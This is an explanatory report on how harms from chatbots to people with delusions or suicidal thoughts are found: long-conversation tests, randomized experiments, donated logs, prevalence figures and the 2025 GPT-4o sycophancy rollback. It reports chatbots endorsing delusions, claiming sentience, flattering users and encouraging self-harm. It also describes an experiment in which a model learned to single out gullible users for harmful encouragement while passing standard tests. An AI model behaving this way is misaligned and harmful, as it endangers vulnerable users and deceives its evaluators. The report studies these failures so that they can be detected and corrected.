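| Original replies | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |

The original replies are a misleading baseline for the first three behaviors. The researchers picked these excerpts because the chatbot had behaved badly in them, so a second attempt by the same model would usually look better. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but it endorsed delusions less than half as often when retested. Part of the drop may also come from memory or hidden instructions in the original conversations that the test could not reproduce.

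The retested GPT-4o is a fairer baseline. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 are both much newer, but while GPT-5.4 did far better than the retested GPT-4o, Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions more often. OpenAI's own models did not improve steadily either, since GPT-4 Turbo, which came before GPT-4o, endorsed delusions in only 18.5% of replies.

A model can also avoid one harm without preventing another. The small model Qwen3.5-9B endorsed delusions in only 9.0% of replies but discouraged self-harm in only 5.7%. The exact percentages in all these comparisons are uncertain because the automated grading matched human judgments only about 78% of the time.

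Longer histories made GPT-5.4 less safe. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. GPT-5.2 had improved with Lee, perhaps because the two tests had different starting points. Lee's first test messages came with no history, so the opening 50 turns gave the model its first evidence that he was ill. Moore and colleagues' excerpts from real logs already contained such evidence, and the extra messages may mainly have added more bad replies from the original chatbot for the model to imitate. Claude Opus 4.5's average safety score fits this explanation, since it rose from 1.96 to 2.79 over the first 50 turns, then fell to 2.47 with the full history.

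### The case for testing trajectories

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Hamilton Morrin and his co-authors conclude from such results that evaluators should grade the whole conversation, because a single grade at the end can't show when the model first endorsed a delusion, whether it later corrected itself or how soon it suggested help. They compare this to how examiners assess trainee doctors, by watching an entire interview with an actor. They also want researchers to check short tests against conversations of realistic length, because harmful conversations often run to hundreds of exchanges.

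Developers have begun to run longer tests. In October 2025 OpenAI published a 40-turn evaluation of replies about suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation lengthened, while the October version was steadier. Two months later Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published results from multi-turn tests, but only as overall figures, which could hide a decline late in the conversation.

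The case for longer tests is strong, but three of the five people making it helped produce some of the evidence. Joshua Au Yeung worked on psychosis-bench, and Morrin and Thomas Pollak worked on the study of Lee. In that study, Grok 4.1 Fast already had a risk score of 1.65 with no history, so a single message could reveal the problem with much less testing. Morrin and his co-authors accept that checks of single replies remain essential for acute dangers.

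They also point out that even a complete transcript doesn't reveal a user's mental state, because two people can write similar words while one is calm and the other is becoming manic. They propose asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence and how strongly they want to continue, then tracking their sleep and behavior.

### Advantages and limits compared with cases

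A researcher can send the same message to ten models and repeat it as often as needed, whereas a clinician can't rerun Ms. A's first night with a different chatbot. Repetition helps distinguish a consistent fault from a single bad reply. For example, Nicholls and colleagues generated five more replies from Grok to a message that expressed suicidal thoughts as a metaphor. Four affirmed the thoughts and one hedged.

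Developers can also test a model before anyone uses it. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 4.5 includes a measure of how often the model encouraged delusions. Such testing works only if the developer looks for the right fault and acts on the result. OpenAI's checks did not stop the release of a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

Researchers largely learned which faults to look for from reported cases. Shen and her colleagues cite press reports from 2025 as background to their study, Au Yeung and Nicholls based their scenarios on reported cases, and Moore used messages written by users who had been harmed. Weilnhammer's profiles represent common psychiatric conditions, so they depend less on individual cases, but that study also cites anecdotal reports of mental health crises. Reported cases also led George Somers to test thalidomide on rabbits.

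None of these tests reproduces weeks of use. The DelusionEval and Lee studies also left out memory across chats, and both sent messages through the developer interface, where a model can behave differently than in the consumer app. More importantly, the tests leave out the illness itself. Lee does not lose sleep, stop eating or become more convinced after reading a reply, so his test can only show that a model wrote something dangerous.

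### Experiments on people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people to test how a chatbot's replies change what people believe. In one, which their 2025 preprint describes in detail, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic chatbot or a less agreeable one.

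People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies higher and were more willing to use it again. Because people were assigned to the chatbots at random, the difference in replies almost certainly caused these effects. This is the most direct evidence that an agreeable chatbot can make someone surer of a doubtful belief. But the quarrels were fairly minor, and being too sure of one's side in an argument is very far from psychosis.

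Sycophancy is also too broad a term for the danger. Nicholls and colleagues scored praise of the user separately from acceptance of the delusion and found that the two did not consistently occur together. Some of the most damaging replies contained no praise. A developer who reduced only flattery could therefore leave the worse problem, acceptance of delusions, in place.

In the longest experiment, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics.

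People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Participants chose how long to talk, so this comparison was not randomized. The analysis adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but someone who had a bad second week could have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result.

In the randomized comparisons, people using either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those using text when daily time was held constant. But the voices led people to talk for longer, so holding time constant removes part of their effect and weakens randomization's protection against confounding.

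| Comparison | Randomized? | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic or less agreeable chatbot | Yes | Sycophancy made people surer they were right and less willing to make amends |
| AI or human advice | No | 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did |
| Voice or text | Yes, then adjusted for time | Slightly less loneliness and dependence with voice |
| Personal or open-ended topics | Yes, then adjusted for time | Slightly more loneliness but less dependence with personal topics |
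| Longer or shorter daily use | No | More loneliness and dependence with longer use |

Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they could not tell whether chatbot use caused changes that all the groups shared. Their main outcomes also did not include delusions. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28, whereas the 13-year-old girl recalled talking to her chatbot for five hours a night. A trial that assigned people to that much use would be hard to justify, so evidence about such heavy use has to come from people who chose it.

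## Evidence from conversation logs

Conversation logs record heavy chatbot use as it happened, sometimes over months. Developers hold the logs of all their users but rarely know which users are ill. Hospital staff diagnose patients but seldom see what they typed to a chatbot. Outside researchers have only the logs that people choose to donate.

### How developers search live conversations

A developer can search for signs of illness in what users write or for faults in the model's replies. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of chats, so for either search the developer writes a definition of what to look for, has a model apply it to conversations, and checks a sample of the results against human judgment. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) defines mental health emergencies to include psychosis and mania, as well as milder signals such as isolated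 delusions.

OpenAI began such searches only after users had come to harm. Its investigators had been looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. By April 2026, trained staff at the company were also reading flagged conversations in context, because software can miss what a user intends (OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026)).

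Faults in replies are harder to define in advance. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method in which AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow it, for ones in which the user becomes more upset. The judges then assess whether ChatGPT's replies were to blame. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT had kept a user waiting for hours for work it could not do.

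This method would probably miss many conversations that reinforce a delusion, because the user may be pleased with them. For example, ChatGPT told the man in London that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment".

### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI published its estimates on 27 October 2025. The last column converts them into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users cited in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

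| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. The message figure for suicide uses a broader definition that includes implicit signs. OpenAI called all of these figures initial estimates that might change materially, and its posts on detection from April and May 2026 do not update them. The May post, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), introduces temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, but only for suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

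The 0.07% is the share of users who showed possible signs of illness, whatever ChatGPT replied. Someone who has had schizophrenia for twenty years and mentions hearing voices could count, even if ChatGPT told him to see his doctor. The software developer who thought her husband was writing her chatbot's replies might not count, if she never typed that belief. The number of people ChatGPT made ill could therefore be lower or higher than 560,000.

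A better estimate of harm would require knowing how many of these people received a reply that endorsed a delusion. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, but it did not say how often such replies occurred in ordinary use before or after the update.

Prevalence estimates also depend heavily on the definition of a mental health conversation. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, ran a classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. They found that 0.21% involved a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, while 4.90%, about 23 times as many, contained some mental health content.

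Readers can quickly lose the distinction between signs of possible suicidal intent and intent itself. *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a policy brief by Agnew, Moore and colleagues, cites OpenAI as estimating that more than a million users a week "show suicidal intent", but OpenAI had written of indicators of *potential* planning or intent.

### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

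When a condition is rare, even an accurate detector produces many false alarms. Suppose that 0.07% of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector has 90% *sensitivity* (it flags 90% of those users) and 99.9% *specificity* (it does not flag 99.9% of the other users).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs present | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Signs absent | 999 | 998,301 | 999,300 |
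| Total | 1,629 | 998,371 | 1,000,000 |

Only 630 of the 1,629 alarms are correct, or about 39%.

A real classifier can do much worse. McBain and colleagues built one with 87% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 67% of its alarms were correct in a test sample. Those figures imply that about one in ten conversations in the sample concerned mental health. At a prevalence of 0.07%, a classifier with the same sensitivity and specificity would raise 50,574 alarms per million users, and 1.2% of them would be correct. This calculation is not a test of OpenAI's system, because McBain and colleagues' classifier looks for mental health content in general. OpenAI gave no error rates for its own system.

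A developer that only wants to estimate prevalence can subtract the false alarms, but it has to know their rate very precisely. The detector in the table flags 0.163% of users. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy users, the true prevalence is 0.07%. If it wrongly flags 0.05% of them, the true prevalence is 0.13%, almost twice as high. This is why OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly.

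Acting on individual alarms is harder. Among 800 million weekly users, the detector would flag 1.3 million people a week, about 800,000 of them wrongly. Showing someone a helpline number by mistake does little damage, but wrongly alerting a parent or blocking an account could do a lot. With enough human reviewers, many of the false alarms could be removed, but the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up.

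### What Anthropic found in Claude's replies

Anthropic has published figures that concern the model's replies more directly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for *disempowerment*, meaning that a chatbot leaves someone with false beliefs, or with value judgments or actions that don't reflect the person's own values. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

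Anthropic found severe potential for distorting reality, which includes confirming delusions and inventing information, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The similarity to OpenAI's 0.07% is a coincidence, because OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness over a week, while Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude's replies could have misled someone.

In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted on one. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most still held the belief. Sharma and colleagues think this figure is probably a minimum, because people may act after the conversation ends and never mention it to Claude. It could also be too high, because even a small false positive rate would inflate a figure this low, and some users may have been convinced before they opened Claude. The larger model's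 ratings were within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the scale has only four levels.

When Claude distorted reality, it mostly did so by agreeing with what users already believed, and it rarely invented things outright. A summary of conversations about grand spiritual identities includes the phrase "you're not crazy", which GPT-4o had used with both Ms. A and the man in London. The summaries don't quote chats verbatim, but the phrase is probably not unique to GPT-4o.

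In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This supports the suspicion that searching for unhappy users would miss many harmful replies. Conversations with this potential also became more common in the set between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or users were choosing different conversations to rate.

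For privacy reasons, the researchers analyzed each conversation separately. If someone like the Danish man had started a new chat each day, they could not have seen his conversations move from everyday tasks to a secret resistance movement.

Anthropic later sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and picked out those in which people wanted personal guidance. According to a passage quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality. The spirituality figure is worrying because mystical ideas are common in chatbot delusions.

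### Logs donated by affected users

Researchers can use donated logs to follow one person across hundreds of conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people's logs. The logs came through a survey, the Human Line Project and journalists. One of the 19 users had died by suicide. The researchers defined 28 behaviors and had a language model check every message for them.

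Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and did so in all but one of the logs. The chatbots also attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people may have been more likely to express romantic interest when they had already settled in for a long talk.

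The users wrote 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of them, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. It discouraged violence after only 16.7% of the 82 messages about harming other people. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence: 17% in one place and a third in another.

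Two of the researchers read every message that the language model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. More than a third of the violence flags were therefore false, even though the logs were chosen because something had gone badly wrong.

Moore and colleagues included only logs with evidence of delusions and had no comparison group of people who used chatbots as heavily but stayed well. The percentages therefore describe what happened to these 19 people but can't show which replies are dangerous.

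In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Ashish Mehta and colleagues used logs from 19 people, collected in the same effort, to test whether chatbots influence users or only echo them. Their statistical model uses the delusional messages each side has already sent to predict whether the next message will endorse a delusion. Each message's influence fades with every turn.

| Influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Share left after one turn |
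|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 22% |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 42% |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 76% |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 75% |

A strength of 1.25 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 3.5. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. Once the chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to continue, and its own earlier messages were the largest influence on average over the logs. This agrees with the experiment on simulated users in which replacing one bad reply made later exchanges safer.

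The model fitted the logs significantly worse when Mehta's team removed the chatbot's influence on the user. They treat this as evidence of a feedback loop but acknowledge that prediction doesn't prove causation, since something outside the log, such as a sleepless night, could drive the delusions.

Labeling errors are another possible explanation. Compared with human raters, the software missed one in five of the users' delusional messages, and a third of the user messages it flagged were not delusional. If it missed a user's delusional message but flagged the chatbot's echo of it, the echo would help predict the user's next delusional message even if the echo had no effect on the user.

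### Linking a log to a patient

The donated logs came without official diagnoses or medical outcomes, and only four of the 19 people in Moore's study gave their age or sex. Someone who read Ms. A's log without her clinical history could easily have overlooked the stimulant and blamed ChatGPT too much. The Danish man's log corrected the clinical record by showing how grandiose he had been.

The joint UCSF and Stanford project, due to start in 2026, would do this for a group of patients. The researchers plan to compare chat logs with the patients' mental health histories and treatment records, according to UCSF. Karthik Sarma hopes to find markers in the logs that predict a crisis, which companies could use to restrict access or alert a child's parents. The researchers would also need to look for those markers in the logs of people who stayed well, because a marker found in most patients could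 still be a false alarm nearly every time it appeared among hundreds of millions of users.

Conversation logs linked to medical records could show whether delusional messages began before or after a patient stopped sleeping or changed medication. Researchers could also test a detector against a psychiatrist's diagnosis instead of another person's reading of the same text. If a developer replaced a model for all its users on one day, researchers could compare how patients' illnesses developed before and after the change, though the evidence would still be observational.

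Privacy law makes it hard to link medical records to chat logs without the patient's help. HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, restricts what hospitals and insurers can disclose, so a hospital can't simply send OpenAI a list of psychotic patients and ask for their chats. HIPAA generally doesn't cover what people type into an ordinary consumer chatbot. European law gives health data special protection, and researchers usually need explicit consent or a specific legal exemption to use it. The simplest route is for patients to download their own logs and share them.

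Someone who is acutely psychotic may be unable to consent to the use of their logs, so researchers may have to wait until the patient recovers. Patients who never recover, or who still trust the chatbot more than the doctor, would then be underrepresented. Logs also contain private details about relatives and partners who have not consented. Some logs will no longer exist. The 19-year-old's treatment plan, for example, included deleting his chat history.

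Protecting donors' privacy also limits what other scientists can check. Moore's team removed identifying details and will not release the full logs. Mehta's team plans to publish only a yes-or-no label for each message, so outsiders can rerun the statistics but not judge for themselves whether a message was delusional.

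## Which source detected the harm first

Being first to detect a harm can mean suspecting it first, publishing the first evidence of it, or prompting the first correction. In the case of GPT-4o and delusions, clinicians' case reports were not first in any of these senses, although a psychiatrist had predicted the problem before the model existed. In the bromide case, clinicians seem to have been first.

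These are the main dates for GPT-4o:

| Date | Event | Source of the warning or action |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | An editorial predicts chatbot delusions | A psychiatrist's speculation |
| March 2025 | Strange emails reach OpenAI's executives | Users |
| April 2025 | Staff find a planned update "off" | OpenAI's testers |
| 25 April 2025 | OpenAI completes the release | Developer |
| 25 April 2025 | Researchers post a test of an older GPT-4o's replies to delusions | Laboratory |
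| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI starts to withdraw the update | Users' complaints about flattery |
| 4 May 2025 | Rolling Stone reports on delusions | Relatives |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | Developer |
| Late 2025 | Psychosis-bench and the report on Ms. A appear | Laboratory and clinic |
| August 2026 | The Danish man's psychiatrists post their report | Clinic |

### The first suspicions

AI researchers worried about sycophancy well before psychiatrists had cases to report. One researcher warned of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to a New York Times investigation that Khaleej Times reprinted. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, asked the company's technology about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts around 2020 and sometimes received disturbing, detailed guidance. She told The New York Times that some of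 the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, whose group later searched the Danish hospital records, linked chatbots to delusions in an editorial in August 2023. He had been experimenting with ChatGPT and had a "gut feeling" that it could be risky for people prone to delusions, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. One of his invented examples was a user who stays up all night with a chatbot, works out how to save the planet and emails the plan to Al Gore. Less than two years later, the Danish man wrote to politicians about protecting Europe from tariffs.

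The prediction was very good, but *Chatbots and delusions* describes it as speculation at the time. A developer could not have learned from it which model was at fault or what the model had written. A developer could have used it to decide what to test, and *Risks from Language Models for Automated Mental Healthcare* (2024) describes tests, informed by psychiatrists' expertise, of how models reply to signs of psychosis and mania. Those tests took place before any clinician had published a case of delusions linked to a chatbot.

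The first known signs of trouble from users reached OpenAI in March 2025, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked some of his staff to investigate. That month a woman also filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission over her son's "delusional breakdown", according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*.

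The emails and the complaint each described a single case, much as a doctor's case report does, but without a diagnosis or a medical history. They arrived early because nobody had to review or publish them.

### How the April update passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, explained what had gone wrong. During training, the company scores a model's sample replies with several reward signals, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

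The update then went through four kinds of checks:

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Prepared tests of math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| A/B test | Ratings and usage among a small group of real users | Users liked it |
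| Spot checks | Experienced staff talking to the model | Some thought it felt slightly off |

None of the formal checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not part of the release process.

An A/B test gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares the groups. This test measured nearly the same thing the training had rewarded. If a model has learned to win approval by flattering people, a test that counts approval will score the flattery as an improvement. The Times reports that users given the new version also came back more often, which OpenAI's product team was tracking as a sign of success.

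Average ratings would probably not have revealed a rare harm anyway. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be about 70 people if the test had 100,000 users. Even if the update harmed all 70, the overall ratings would barely change, and some of the 70 might be among the users most satisfied with the update.

An experiment had demonstrated this danger five months earlier. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-style chats, only 2% of the users gave a thumbs-up to harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify those users and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The trained models often scored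 no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

The simulated users' descriptions included hints that they were gullible or dependent, which probably made them easier to pick out than real people. There is also no evidence that GPT-4o learned to single out vulnerable users. But the experiment suggests that adding a standard sycophancy test to OpenAI's checks would not have fully solved the problem. Such a test might well have caught the April update, whose flattery was blatant, but missed a model that behaved badly with only a few people.

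OpenAI and three of its employees describe the testers' warning differently. The company says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in the update. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal review. Either way, people who talked to the model before its release noticed a problem that the measurements had missed, and OpenAI released the update because the measurements were good.

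### What the rollback corrected

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users complained right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

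The rollback was the first corrective action, and it was very fast. No doctor was involved, because any user could recognize the flattery from a single reply. Slashdot's headline, *After Reddit Thread on 'ChatGPT-Induced Psychosis', OpenAI Rolls Back GPT4o Update*, implies that reports of psychosis prompted the rollback, but OpenAI and the Times describe it as a response to sycophancy in general.

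The rollback also left much of the problem in place, because the restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, but OpenAI wanted to keep the March version's gains in math, science and coding.

Two of the best-known cases began after the rollback. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT about pi in May 2025, and it soon told him he was creating a new framework for understanding the world, according to Michigan Public (2026). Eugene Torres, a New York accountant, began discussing whether reality is a simulation the same month, according to The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025). Ms. A's first episode probably also came after the rollback, because she relapsed three months after that episode while using GPT-5, which came out in August.

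The first public evidence about GPT-4o and delusions came from a laboratory, on the day OpenAI completed the release. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on ten prompts, two for each of five psychiatric symptoms. In one, the user believed he was dead, and a reply passed only if it told him he was probably alive. GPT-4o answered the delusion prompts appropriately about 45% of the time, even with instructions based on therapy guidelines. The researchers thought sycophancy was the likely reason. They tested a November 2024 version, so at least part of the problem predated the spring updates.

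Two prompts are weak evidence, and failing to correct a delusion is less serious than endorsing it. The test was also misleading about mania. The models responded to it appropriately almost every time, so anyone relying on that result would not have expected a case like that of the man in London, whose mania GPT-4o encouraged over a long conversation.

Evidence of harm to actual people came from relatives. A 27-year-old teacher wrote on Reddit that her partner believed ChatGPT was giving him "the answers to the universe". She had read his chat logs and found that ChatGPT talked to him as if he were a messiah. Others replied with similar stories. Rolling Stone reported on the thread on 4 May, and its article is the earliest press coverage that Pierre and colleagues cite.

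A correction aimed at delusions did not come until August. On 4 August, OpenAI acknowledged in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". GPT-5, released that month, was less validating, but the correction was incomplete. In OpenAI's test on more than 1,000 mental health conversations, the first GPT-5 gave the desired kind of reply 27% of the time, compared with 92% after an October update. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so the 27% does not describe ordinary use. OpenAI also added psychosis, mania and emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models.

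According to the Times, OpenAI recognized the pattern from the April episode, its study with MIT, and users' accounts online and in emails. Clinical case reports could not have contributed much because there were hardly any. By November 2025 the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, but Pierre and colleagues, whose report came out around the end of the year, knew of only one earlier case in the psychiatric literature, the bromide poisoning. Clinicians did help as advisers on the correction, and more than 170 of them wrote model answers or rated replies for OpenAI.

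### How long case reports take

Caldwell and Ho submitted their report on the man in New Hampshire on 15 August 2025. The journal accepted it after 41 days and published it 96 days later, on 30 December. The report is about two pages long and took four and a half months to publish.

The Danish case appeared online in August 2026, about 16 months after the events of spring 2025. The report went up on a preprint server four days after the psychiatrists submitted it, so journal review did not cause the delay. For about six months after the man left hospital, his psychiatrists did not know how much ChatGPT had contributed. They then had to read his log, obtain his consent and write the report, which he checked before they posted it. The delay would have been shorter if the ward had followed up when he first mentioned ChatGPT.

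The report on Ms. A came out faster. Her second episode was no earlier than August 2025, so the report appeared less than five months after it.

Medical journals can accept articles very quickly. *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* accepted a new editorial by Østergaard (2025), *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions*, in two days. But an editorial is easier to check than a patient's history, and Østergaard wrote this one partly to ask other clinicians for case reports.

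Laboratory studies are also slow if they go through a journal. *JAMA Psychiatry* published Elaine Shen's tests of ChatGPT almost seven months after her team ran them, according to the date in Psychiatric News Alert. Researchers who test models usually post their results online first, as Moore and Grabb's team did. Psychiatrists can do the same, but they have to protect the patient's identity and often wait to see whether the patient recovers.

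Slow publication also keeps clinicians from learning of each other's cases, so doctors who have each seen one case may all think theirs is an oddity. When Caldwell and Ho wrote their report, they knew of no case of AI psychosis in someone with another mental health condition. Ms. A, who had depression and anxiety, was such a patient, but the report on her had not yet been published.

### The bromide case

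For the man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide, the sequence was much shorter:

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| He asks ChatGPT about replacing chloride | Probably before mid-2024 |
| He enters hospital | After three months of eating bromide |
| Doctors and poison specialists suspect bromide | Early in his stay |
| He tells them about ChatGPT | Later in his three-week stay |
| The doctors publish their report | 5 August 2025 |
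| OpenAI comments to the press | August 2025 |

The first date is an inference. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* names two likely model versions, both of which preceded GPT-4o's release in May 2024. If the date is right, more than a year passed between the advice and the report.

The clinicians appear to have been the first to suspect the link and the first to publish evidence for it. They asked ChatGPT the question themselves only afterwards.

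It is unclear whether the report led to a correction. According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, an OpenAI spokesperson said in 2025 that the company's safety teams were working to reduce the risks and train its products to suggest seeking professional advice. The article mentions no specific change to answers about bromide. By then OpenAI had moved most users to newer models, so a warning about the older model had limited use.

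### Why testers miss rare failures

Suppose that a model makes a certain dangerous mistake in one of every 100,000 ordinary conversations. The chance that a tester sees no example in *n* randomly chosen conversations is 0.99999ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs this to be no more than 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99999) ≈ 300,000

With 1,000 conversations, the chance of seeing the mistake is about 1%. A quick way to get the same answer is to divide 3 by the failure rate.

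*Chatbots and delusions* reports that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion prompts a day. If an average conversation has ten prompts, which is a guess, users have about 250 million conversations a day. At that rate, they would have 300,000 conversations in under two minutes and encounter the mistake about 2,500 times a day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get around the problem by sampling many answers to each question. A question that produces a safe answer on one attempt may produce a dangerous one in 1% of attempts. They estimate the probability of a dangerous answer, *p*, for each question and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). The highest scores tend to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions, so a tester can extend the line to predict the highest scores among many more questions. When they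 used 900 questions to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

Testing a model before release can detect psychiatric harm only if the test questions resemble the ones people will later ask and the tester knows which behavior to measure. A tester who had never thought of bromide would not have measured how often the model recommended it.

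OpenAI now addresses the first difficulty by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had newer models rewrite the last reply in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. Another model then graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. For behaviors whose frequency changed by at least half after release, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

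Such a replay might have exposed the problem with GPT-4o. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so 300,000 replayed messages would include about 30. If the model endorsed delusions in half of its replies to them, there would be about 15 examples. But someone would have had to tell the grader to look for them, and in April 2025 OpenAI was not even checking updates for sycophancy.

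The replay also has limits. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that the method cannot measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The replay regenerates only one reply, so it cannot follow a user who becomes more convinced over weeks. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It can test a model before anyone uses it, but it depends on conversations that people have already had with an older model.

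### From a bad reply to a published case

Clinicians have the opposite problem, because users encounter rare failures immediately but very few of those failures become case reports. The example below starts with the 2,500 failures a day calculated above, or 75,000 in a 30-day month, and assumes each one affects a different person. All the rates are invented.

| Step | Invented rate | People remaining |
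|---|---|---|
| Receives the dangerous reply | – | 75,000 |
| Becomes ill, or more ill, because of it | 1 in 100 | 750 |
| Sees a psychiatrist | 1 in 5 | 150 |
| Psychiatrist learns of the chatbot and suspects it | 1 in 10 | 15 |
| Psychiatrist writes a case report | 1 in 10 | 1.5 |
| Journal publishes it | 2 in 3 | 1 |

A month of failures therefore produces one published case, perhaps a year later. If psychiatrists asked every patient about chatbots and so recognized five times as many cases, there would be five reports instead of one, but they would not come out sooner because writing and reviewing them would take just as long.

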